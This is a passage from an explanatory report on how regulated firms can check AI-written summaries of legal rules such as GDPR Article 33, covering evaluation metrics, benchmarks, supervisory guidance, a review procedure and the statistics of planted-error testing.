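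The organisers acknowledged that RePASs handles copied text poorly. They plan to penalise excessive copying and to have language models assess how well the answers read. Neither change would restore a missing exemption. A firm that uses a metric to improve its summaries should therefore judge the results with a different method, ideally one that the summarising system cannot use.

### Similar scores without the source

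In September 2026, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues found a more worrying weakness when they tested small models that financial firms can run on their own computers if they cannot send confidential questions to an outside service (*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Two of the models answered questions about the Abu Dhabi rules with and without the relevant passages.

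Removing the passages barely changed the scores. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.668 to 0.657, and Teuken-7B from 0.673 to 0.662. But when the researchers read the answers written without passages, they found misstated obligations, missing binding conditions and no citations.

The components explain how this happened. The table also includes the experts' answers, the copied sentences and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The results come from different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

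| Text scored | Support | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' answers | 0.764 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| Copied obligation sentences | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) with passages | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.877 | 0.735 |

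Without the passages, Qwen's coverage fell by 0.132, but its contradiction score also fell, by 0.108, which cancelled most of the loss. Vague answers contain little that a rule could contradict. They also get high support scores, because a general remark about compliance usually matches some sentence in a long passage.

DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. It listed most of the obligations, but much of what it wrote had no clear support in any single passage. Its combined score was still close to the 0.725 that Qwen achieved after seeing a few example answers. Qwen's answers were much better supported, but their coverage was only 0.371. A compliance officer would need to know which of these problems an answer had, and the combined score doesn't show that.

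RePASs compares an answer with the passages the system retrieved, so it may not penalize poor retrieval. If the search misses an exemption, omitting it from the answer does not lower the score. Retrieving extra passages can lower the score, because they may contain more obligations for the answer to cover.

Deußer and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank systems by RePASs alone. The tests without passages covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, and neither model is among the strongest available. But the weakness is in the metric, so a better model could also score well with a vague answer.

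### Linking rules to their exceptions

Even a perfect coverage score would not show which duty an exception limits. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify that duty. Its benchmark, NormBench, has 2,290 items from Chinese laws and policies, US tax law, the GDPR (95 items) and company policies. 500 of the Chinese provisions appear both in the original and in an official translation.

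A model has to turn each provision into a tree. Every branch records a rule's modality, conditions and effect, and links each part to the exact words in the provision. An exception goes into two branches, as a condition of its own branch and as an exclusion from the general rule. Article 33(1) would have these branches:

- **General rule:** If there is a personal data breach, and it is *not* "unlikely to result in a risk", the controller must notify the authority.
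- **Exception:** If the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk", the controller need not notify the authority.

Span faithfulness measures whether the words that the model attributes to the provision appear in it. Node F1 measures whether the model identified and labelled the right pieces of text, and edge F1 measures whether it linked them correctly.

| Score | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
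| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Span faithfulness | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.707 |
| Node F1 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.429 |
| Edge F1 | 0.246 | 0.215 | 0.228 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are much better at finding relevant text than at assembling it into the right rule. A tree of genuine quotations can look trustworthy even when it attaches an exception to the wrong duty.

The gap between GPT-5.2's span faithfulness (0.79) and its edge score (0.22) exaggerates this problem, though. Span faithfulness measures only whether the quoted words appear in the source, while a link can be correct only if the pieces at both ends are correct. If a model gets about 45% of the pieces right, and errors at the two ends are independent, it will get both ends right for about 20% of links. Much of the low edge score may therefore come from choosing or labelling the wrong words. Human annotators also found the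 task difficult, agreeing on the full pattern of exceptions in 65.9% of cases before they discussed their answers.

Nested exceptions made the task harder. GPT-5.2's edge F1 was 0.22 for text without an exception, 0.18 with one exception and 0.07 when an exception had its own exception. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.24 to 0.13 over the same range. Article 9 of the GDPR, on sensitive data, has this nested form. Scores were low even without exceptions, so nesting explains only part of the difficulty.

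NormBench tests parsing rather than summarization, so a model that keeps most of Article 33's wording could write a faithful summary even if it could not produce the tree. The main results also appear to come from Chinese provisions, and newer models have since replaced the three in the table.

Firms that work in several languages may face a further problem. Claude Opus 4.5 produced trees of similar quality in Chinese and English, but its two trees for the same provision often differed in structure, with an average F1 match of only 0.38. The researchers found that translation sometimes made it less clear which clause an exception belonged to.

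Giving a model the tree along with the law did not reliably make its legal answers more accurate. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 42.0%, but GPT-4o mini's fell from 45.7% to 41.1%. DeepSeek gained 6.25 percentage points on questions where an exception decided the outcome, but only 0.5 points across all questions about laws with exceptions. A firm might therefore use trees only for complicated provisions.

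Experts would still have to correct the trees. The team drafted them with a language model and audited 200 of the drafts. Only 40% had the right structure without editing, and the figure fell to 25% for nested exceptions. Producing the whole collection took about 232 expert-hours, or roughly six minutes per item.

### Translating a rule into logic

A tree shows how a provision fits together, while a logical translation lets a program work out what follows from it. Defeasible deontic logic, which allows one rule to defeat another, is better suited to regulations than standard deontic logic. It marks obligations with [O], prohibitions with [F] and permissions with [P]. A simplified version of Article 33(1) would be:

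- **Rule 1:** breach(X), aware(X) ⇒ [O] notify(X)
- **Rule 2:** breach(X), riskUnlikely(X) ⇒ [P] ¬notify(X)
- **Priority:** Rule 2 defeats Rule 1.

If a summary drops the exception, its translation would contain only Rule 1. A program could then apply the article's rules and the summary's rules to the same hypothetical breach. For a lost laptop protected by strong encryption, the article permits the controller not to notify, while the summary requires notification. This comparison tests what a reader would do, so a harmless change in wording should not affect the result.

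Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested whether language models could translate legal text into this logic. They used part of an Australian consumer protection code on handling telephone and internet customers' complaints, which experts had already translated into 52 rules. Judged against the experts' version, the models labelled every obligation, prohibition and permission correctly, but even the best set-ups fully matched only 36 of the 52 rules (69%).

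The models often included too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. Some joined conditions with "and" when the code had "or". The match rate penalises some reasonable translations, because a model could split one rule into several that together meant the same thing. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Experts translate the same law differently. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders translated provisions of Australia's copyright law. When they worked independently, about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. A difference between a translated regulation and a translated summary may therefore come from the translation rather than the summary.

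Using the same terms for both texts should help, but it is not a complete solution. When Horner and colleagues gave models a list of terms from earlier translations, the models reused more of those terms, but often in the wrong places.

### Detecting changes in legal meaning

Researchers have also built classifiers that compare two versions of a law to detect whether an amendment changes its meaning. The same approach could compare a rule with its summary.

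Language models can classify changes between legal provisions well when someone has already paired the provisions. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of successive EU laws, DeepSeek-V3.2 classified changes with a macro F1 of 91.6%. Macro F1 averages the scores for each type of change, so rare types count as much as common ones. When the model also had to find the matching provision, its score fell to 56.8%. A system that compares embeddings got the best score on this combined task, 60.0%.

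Pairing is likely to be harder for summaries than for successive versions of a law, which usually share most of their wording and numbering. One summary sentence may combine three paragraphs of a regulation with a definition from elsewhere. A firm can make pairing easier by requiring the summary to cite the paragraph behind each statement.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared proposed and final rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They first extracted obligations with a program that searched for modal verbs, then used a language model to check the results. In a sample of 66 obligations, they accepted 63, ten of which were borderline. The other three came from sentences in which the agency "may publish" something, which the system had treated as duties on companies.

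An accurate list can still be incomplete. For one proposed rule, the first pass found 569 obligations, and a second pass found another 278. Many of those missed in the first pass were in passive sentences or definitions. A firm that relied on the first pass to check for omissions would have started with a list missing at least 32% of the obligations.

Fan and Yao then used embedding similarity to classify changes, treating those with a similarity between 0.85 and 0.95 as editorial and those between 0.55 and 0.85 as substantive. The two researchers also independently judged whether each change would make a regulated party behave differently.

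The researchers agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.816). The similarity method barely agreed with their final labels (kappa of 0.137) and missed almost half of the substantive changes. People who share a written test can therefore judge consistently whether a change in law matters in practice, but similarity between embeddings is a poor substitute for their judgment.

### Article 33, field by field

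A simpler comparison combines parts of these methods without producing a single score. It breaks the rule and the summary into the same fields and compares each pair. Consider this invented summary:

> Unless a breach is unlikely to result in a risk, controllers should notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of it and must document it. They must give reasons for a late notification.

| Field | Article 33 | Summary | Relation |
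| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty-holder | The controller | Controllers | Same |
| Force of the notification rule | Duty ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") | Weaker |
| Recipient | The authority competent under Article 55 | The supervisory authority | Silent on which one |
| Start of the 72 hours | The controller becomes aware of the breach | The breach happens | Altered |
| Speed | Without undue delay | Not stated | Silent |
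| Outer limit | 72 hours, where feasible | 72 hours | Stronger |
| Exception to notification | Risk is unlikely | Risk is unlikely | Same |
| Late notification | Give reasons | Give reasons | Same |
| Breaches to document | All | All except those unlikely to result in a risk | Weaker |
| Processor's duty | Tell the controller without undue delay | Not stated | Silent |

The error about documentation is easy to miss because the summary includes both the duty and the exception, in almost the same words as the article. But the summary applies the exception to both duties, whereas the article applies it only to notification. Checking only whether the summary mentions documentation would not reveal the error. The table reveals it because it records which breaches each duty covers.

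A lawyer could fill in the Article 33 column, and a language model could fill in the summary column. If the model quoted the summary, a program could check that the quoted words appear there. The model would have to write "not stated" where the summary has no matching information, so a reviewer could see the omission.

The relation in the last column comes from testing entailment in both directions, one field at a time. Whether "72 hours" entails "72 hours, where feasible" is a much narrower question than whether a whole summary is faithful. The reviewer can then ignore differences that don't matter to the intended reader.

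Nobody seems to have measured how accurately models can complete such a table for summaries of regulations. The table also becomes unwieldy when exceptions have exceptions. Article 9 would need separate rows for the ban on processing sensitive data, the consent that lifts it and the national law that restores it, with notes showing which row overrides which. NormBench suggests that models are least reliable at identifying these overrides, so a lawyer should check them first.

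## How a regulated firm can check its summaries

Regulators mostly leave firms to decide how much checking an AI summary needs. Several expect firms to test and supervise generative AI, but none of the texts discussed here sets a binding minimum for how faithful a summary must be. A firm therefore has to design its own check and find out how many errors it misses.

### Binding duties and guidance

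A regulated firm's most important binding duty is to comply with the rule itself. A controller that notifies the authority late because it trusted a bad summary has still broken Article 33, which has no exception for such mistakes. Firms also have duties to supervise their staff and systems.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, cites Rule 3110, which requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. Most of the rest is advice that firms "may want to consider", such as testing a model's accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, tracking model versions and having people review the results. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) confirmed that the report creates no new obligations. Writing in a summary that brokers "must store prompt logs" would therefore turn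 a suggestion into a duty, although FINRA's separate record-keeping rules may cover some of the same material.

FINRA found that its member firms use generative AI most often to summarise text and extract information from it. It lists misinterpreted rules among the risks. When it published its next report, on 7 December 2026, 25% of member firms had reported using generative AI, double the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). FINRA also warns in that report that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors. An agent might, for example, read a faulty summary of Article 33 and then close an incident file.

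American bank supervisors have replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on testing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, covers quantitative models but excludes generative AI. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

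The new guidance is easy to summarise badly. Under its main text, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk. Another footnote excludes generative AI, though a bank's own risk management should still guide its controls for such tools. A summary without these two qualifications could lead a bank to think that supervisors don't care how it governs its language models.

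The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework that examiners may use to assess generative AI and agents. The title is the agency's new term for AI, adopted following an executive order. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Errors in a summary could have serious consequences if staff use it to decide whether to file a mandatory report, even though summarizing resembles drafting help.

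Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. But OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now cover AI in every routine bank examination, Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

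Britain's FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Its existing Principle 3 requires a firm to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess the risk of each. The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but gives no figure. A tool that summarises regulations for a firm's own staff would not normally be high-risk, though one that helps a court interpret the law may be.

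The main text for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules of professional conduct. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who use AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion does not specify the size of that set. Courts have been less flexible about filings and have sanctioned lawyers who did not check what AI wrote.

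| Text | Status | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokerage firms | A reasonably designed supervisory system |
| FINRA's 2026 text on generative AI | Mostly suggestions | Testing, logs and human review |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance that excludes generative AI | Validation and independent challenge of quantitative models |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | A tool for examiners | Controls that reflect the consequences of failure |
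| FCA Principle 3 | Binding on the UK firms it covers | Reasonable care in organising and controlling the firm |
| MAS consultation, November 2025 | Proposed guidelines | An inventory and risk assessment of AI uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Checking suited to the tool and the task |

### A procedure in eight steps

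The procedure below checks one summary against one rule. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on regulations, and the evidence for individual steps comes mostly from medicine.

| Step | What the firm does | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Purpose | Writes down who will use the summary and for what decision | Reasoned proposal |
| 2. Source | Records the version, date and jurisdiction | Reasoned proposal |
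| 3. List | Lists the duties, permissions and bans in the source, with their conditions and exceptions, before reading the summary | Evidence from clinical notes, except for the order |
| 4. Presence | Checks whether the summary contains each item the reader needs | Evidence from clinical notes |
| 5. Wording | Compares modal words, numbers, dates and actors by fixed rules | Reasoned proposal |
| 6. Links | Ties each sentence of the summary to the provision behind it | Reasoned proposal with some indirect evidence |
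| 7. Qualified reader | Sends high-consequence items to someone who knows the law | Evidence that people help but miss a lot |
| 8. Log | Records every correction | Reasoned proposal |

### Purpose, source and list

The firm can state a summary's purpose in one line, such as "For incident managers at controllers operating only in Ireland, to decide whether and when to notify the authority." The summary can then name the Irish authority instead of citing Article 55, but it must keep the exception, the time limits and the duty to give reasons for a late notification. The line should stay at the top of the summary so that anyone who later copies the text into a manual for payroll bureaus can see that it was written for a different audience.

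The source record should include the text's language and a saved copy, because official web pages change. It should also list the other provisions the summary depends on. For Article 33, these include the definitions in Article 4 and the exclusion for household activity in Article 2. If any of them changes, the firm needs to recheck the summary. A compliance policy that still cites SR 11-7 as current guidance would fail at this step, even if it describes SR 11-7 accurately.

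Each entry in the list should identify who must act, what they must do, how binding the provision is, what triggers it and what exceptions apply. One entry for Article 33 would be "The controller must give reasons for the delay if it notifies after 72 hours." A lawyer then marks whether each entry is critical for the stated purpose, as this one is for the Irish incident managers.

The list should be made before reading the summary, because someone who has read the summary may look in the source only for what it mentions, though this is a guess about human readers. In their clinical study, Fox and colleagues had models make the list from the transcript alone, but did not test whether the order mattered.

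A model can draft the list. In that study, models recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had written down for the same consultations. This excludes three of the 30 attempts, which had failed an earlier check. Regulations may be harder. A second pass should cover definitions and passive sentences, where Fan and Yao's first pass missed many obligations, and search for words that often introduce limits, such as "unless", "except", "subject to" and "without prejudice to".

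A study of AI-written compliance documents indirectly supports the use of lists. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models write data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. One prompt quoted the legal requirements word for word, and another expanded them into 21 items. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times per model and measured how consistently the same fields appeared.

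| Model | Consistency with the legal text | Consistency with 21 listed items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 |

For most of the models, the detailed prompt also produced the most complete assessments. Across all the prompts, some models left out required content such as how long the company would keep the data. But the list told the models what to write, so the experiment doesn't show that a list helps a reviewer find errors. Long instructions can also make outputs worse. When the models had to produce digital battery passports in a technical format, the share of outputs that followed the format fell from 98% with the regulation's text to 5% with the most detailed prompt.

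### Comparing the two texts

The presence check marks each item on the list as present, partly present or missing. "Partly present" is the most useful mark for a regulation, because it applies when a summary includes the 72-hour deadline but omits "where feasible". Fox and colleagues studied warnings from this kind of check on real notes from AI scribes. Among the flagged notes with a verified omission, about three-quarters of the warnings named the missing fact.

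A simple program can do much of the wording comparison. It needs a table of equivalents, so that "must" and "is required to" match "shall", but "should" and "may" do not. It can list each modal word, number, date and actor in a summary sentence next to those in the provision. A rule that compares what starts each deadline would flag a summary that has "of the breach" where Article 33 has "having become aware".

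The equivalents need care, because EU law counts "three days" differently from "72 hours". If a controller becomes aware of a breach on a Wednesday morning, the 72 hours end on Saturday morning. But under the EU's general rules on time limits, a period in days that would end on a Saturday continues until the end of the next working day, so "three days" would give the controller until Monday night.

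Some mismatches will be harmless. For instance, the OCC framework states that banks "are not required" to define a separate risk appetite for AI. Morrison Foerster's summary has "should not be required", which sounds more like a recommendation to examiners. The program should flag this change, but a reviewer can then dismiss it because a bank would do the same thing under either wording.

Linking each sentence to a provision reveals additions that the list cannot. For example, a sentence about notifying the police would match no paragraph of Article 33. The link should go to the exact paragraph, and someone has to read it, because a sentence can cite a real paragraph and still misstate it.

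*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that shows how such links could work, though it checks summaries of sworn testimony rather than regulations. One model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and another marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. A lawyer can click on a fact to see the testimony behind it. In one example, a summary gives the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but does not mention life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient.

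### What human reviewers catch

The deposition prototype leaves all edits to the lawyer, but Farzi and colleagues report no test of whether lawyers find more errors with it. They cite earlier research in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust. Those results are encouraging only if the experts still found the errors, because a reviewer who trusts a summary too much will also finish quickly. One of the three researchers works for Nextpoint, a company that supported the project.

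Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and physicians missed most of them. This is the most direct evidence on missed errors. Lawyers comparing a summary with a statute have a different task, and with a list they might do much better than the physicians did. But the result is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's signature as proof that a summary is right.

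A second reviewer helps less than a firm might hope. If two reviewers each catch 30% of distortions and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 51%. In practice, the second reviewer will probably miss many of the same subtle errors as the first, so the combined rate will be lower.

Reviewers may also be too quick to accept a warning, as the clinicians who checked the census of AI scribes may have been. A firm could test whether its reviewers are reading the source or simply agreeing with the software by mixing unflagged sentences in with the flagged ones and hiding which are which.

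In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents on accountability for language models. They found that calls for human oversight often don't specify who reviews the output, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule it. For Article 33, a firm could name a data protection lawyer as the reviewer, provide the article and the list along with the summary, and give the lawyer authority to withdraw the summary.

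The Federal Reserve's guidance has a useful standard for choosing this person, although the guidance excludes generative AI. It calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. A junior analyst whose manager ordered the summary may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

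The qualified reader can't check everything, so the firm should send them the items where a mistake would be hard to undo. These include thresholds for mandatory reports, deadlines, exceptions to exceptions, and any statement that no action is necessary. The firm should put its criteria in writing. Fox and colleagues report that when two clinicians applied written criteria to errors in medical notes, 25 of their 32 severity grades matched the existing ones and the rest were one grade away. Nobody seems to have run the same test on legal distortions.

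### Logging corrections

Each log entry should include the original and corrected sentences, the source version, the model version and prompt, the type of distortion, and the step where the firm found it. FINRA suggests keeping much of this information for accountability and troubleshooting.

The log also lets the firm trace and correct errors that staff have copied from a summary into a procedure or a training course. If it shows that reviewers keep finding dropped exceptions that the presence check passed, the list or the wording of its questions probably needs work.

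### Testing the check with planted distortions

A log cannot include errors that nobody found. To estimate how many those are, a firm can put known errors into correct summaries and count how many its procedure finds:

1. A lawyer confirms that a set of summaries is correct for its stated purpose.
2. Someone makes copies and puts one distortion in each, such as a dropped exception, a weakened "must", a changed duty-holder or a missing duty.
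3. A second person confirms that the distortion is there and would change what the reader does.
4. The firm mixes the altered copies with untouched summaries and runs its normal check without telling the reviewers which are which.
5. It reports the misses for each type of distortion, along with the false alarms on untouched summaries.

The planted copies need clear records and must never reach the people who use the summaries.

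Step 3 is harder than it looks. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still present elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place. A tester who deletes an exception from one chapter of a guide should also check the other chapters and the glossary for it.

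Planted errors should also resemble real ones. Ma and colleagues found that most metrics had more trouble detecting wrong details taken from the source than invented ones, so a good test would replace "controller" with "processor", another term from the regulation, rather than with a word that doesn't appear in it. Corrections from the log can provide realistic examples.

A firm that improves its prompts or rules after seeing the results should keep some of the planted summaries for a final test. Fox and colleagues set aside 151 pairs of notes before optimising prompts. The firm should also repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, a provider can update a model after release, so the system that passed may not be the one in use a week later.

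A check that catches every distortion in a test may still miss some in later use. If it misses a share *p* of distortions, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 60 trials, this rate is 4.9%.

| Trials with no misses | Highest compatible miss rate |
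| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If a firm spreads 60 trials evenly over six types of distortion, it has only ten of each. Even if it caught all ten dropped exceptions in the test, it could still be missing a quarter of them in practice. To get the 4.9% limit for every type, it would need 60 trials of each, or 360 in total. The same arithmetic applies to the ABA's example of testing a tool on a smaller set of contracts. If 20 summaries were all accurate, the tool's error rate could still be 14%.

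An overall score can also hide poor detection of one type of error. Suppose a check finds all ten planted errors in each of five types but only two of the ten omitted duties. It still scores 52 out of 60, or 87%.

### How much a warning is worth

The results of the planted test have to be combined with how common distortions are. Suppose a firm has 1,000 summaries and 50 of them, or 5%, omit something important. It uses an automatic check that detects 36.9% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 6.2% of the good ones:

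- True warnings: 0.369 × 50 ≈ 18
- False warnings: 0.062 × 950 ≈ 59
- Missed distortions: 50 − 18 = 32

These detection and false-alarm rates come from the best single-call check for omissions in clinical notes, and the 5% is an assumption. No comparable figures exist for summaries of regulations, so a firm should use its own test results in the same calculation.

In this example, reviewers would read 77 flagged summaries to find 18 bad ones. At 15 minutes each, that is about 19 hours, or roughly an hour for each bad summary found. The 923 summaries without a warning would still include 32 bad ones, or 3.4%, compared with 5% of all summaries. That difference would not justify telling staff that a summary is "verified".

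The value of a warning depends heavily on the starting rate:

| Faulty summaries per 1,000 | True warnings | False warnings | Warnings that are right | Faulty among those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 61 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 18 | 59 | 24% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 74 | 50 | 60% | 14% |

As a firm's summaries improve, a larger share of the check's warnings will be false, even if the check works as well as before. Reviewers may start to ignore the warnings once errors are rare.

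The more cautious pipeline from the same clinical study detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. If 50 summaries were faulty, it would give about 12 true warnings and 26 false ones. Reviewers would have half as many flagged summaries to read, but 38 faulty summaries would go unflagged instead of 32.

The choice between the two pipelines depends on how harmful a missed error would be compared with an unnecessary review. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that someone should be accountable for that choice and record the reasons. A firm might accept many false warnings for a rule with a reporting deadline but prefer the cautious pipeline for background briefings.

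Neither option shows which of the passed summaries are wrong, so reviewers should also read a random sample of them. In a sample of 100 from the 923 in the example, they would find three or four faulty summaries on average if they noticed every error. This is the only step that would show whether the real rate of distortion is near the assumed 5%.

### When checking costs as much as reading

One objection is that someone who lists every duty and exception in a rule has already read it closely and no longer needs a summary. One respondent to the NAEM survey of environment and safety managers similarly complained that checking AI output often used up the time that using AI had saved.

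The objection is usually right for a single reader, because the procedure saves time only if several people use the summary. Suppose a regulation takes two hours to read, its summary takes ten minutes, and the list and checks take six hours. Each reader saves 110 minutes, so the firm breaks even with its fourth reader. If Article 33 takes three minutes to read with care, its summary takes one minute and the checks take half an hour, the firm needs 15 readers to break even. Further summaries of the same rule take less time to check. For example, a new version for processors can reuse most of the list.

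Staff who read the article themselves can also misread its double negative, and nobody seems to have measured whether they make more mistakes than readers of a checked summary. A good summary may be safer for people who would never finish the original, even if it takes the firm longer to produce.

A lighter check makes sense when the summary only helps people decide what to read. In a weekly list of new rules, each summary should get the topic, firms and date right, but a missing exception does little harm if an affected firm goes on to read the rule. The purpose line should say that the summary is only for deciding what to read.

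For some provisions, the summary should only refer the reader to the text. This applies to short provisions, which take hardly longer to read than a summary, and to rules such as Article 9 of the GDPR, where an exception has its own exception and the answer depends on national law. Referring readers to the text is also safer when they are about to make a decision that is hard to reverse, when the text is about to change, or when qualified readers disagree about what it means.

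A pointer for Article 33 could read "Article 33 of the GDPR covers notifying the authority of personal data breaches. Read it before deciding whether or when to notify." The pointer doesn't state the duty, so it can't weaken the duty or omit its exception. The firm still has to check that the link leads to the version in force and that the right people receive the pointer. These include any processors, who might otherwise assume from the word "authority" that the article doesn't apply to them.
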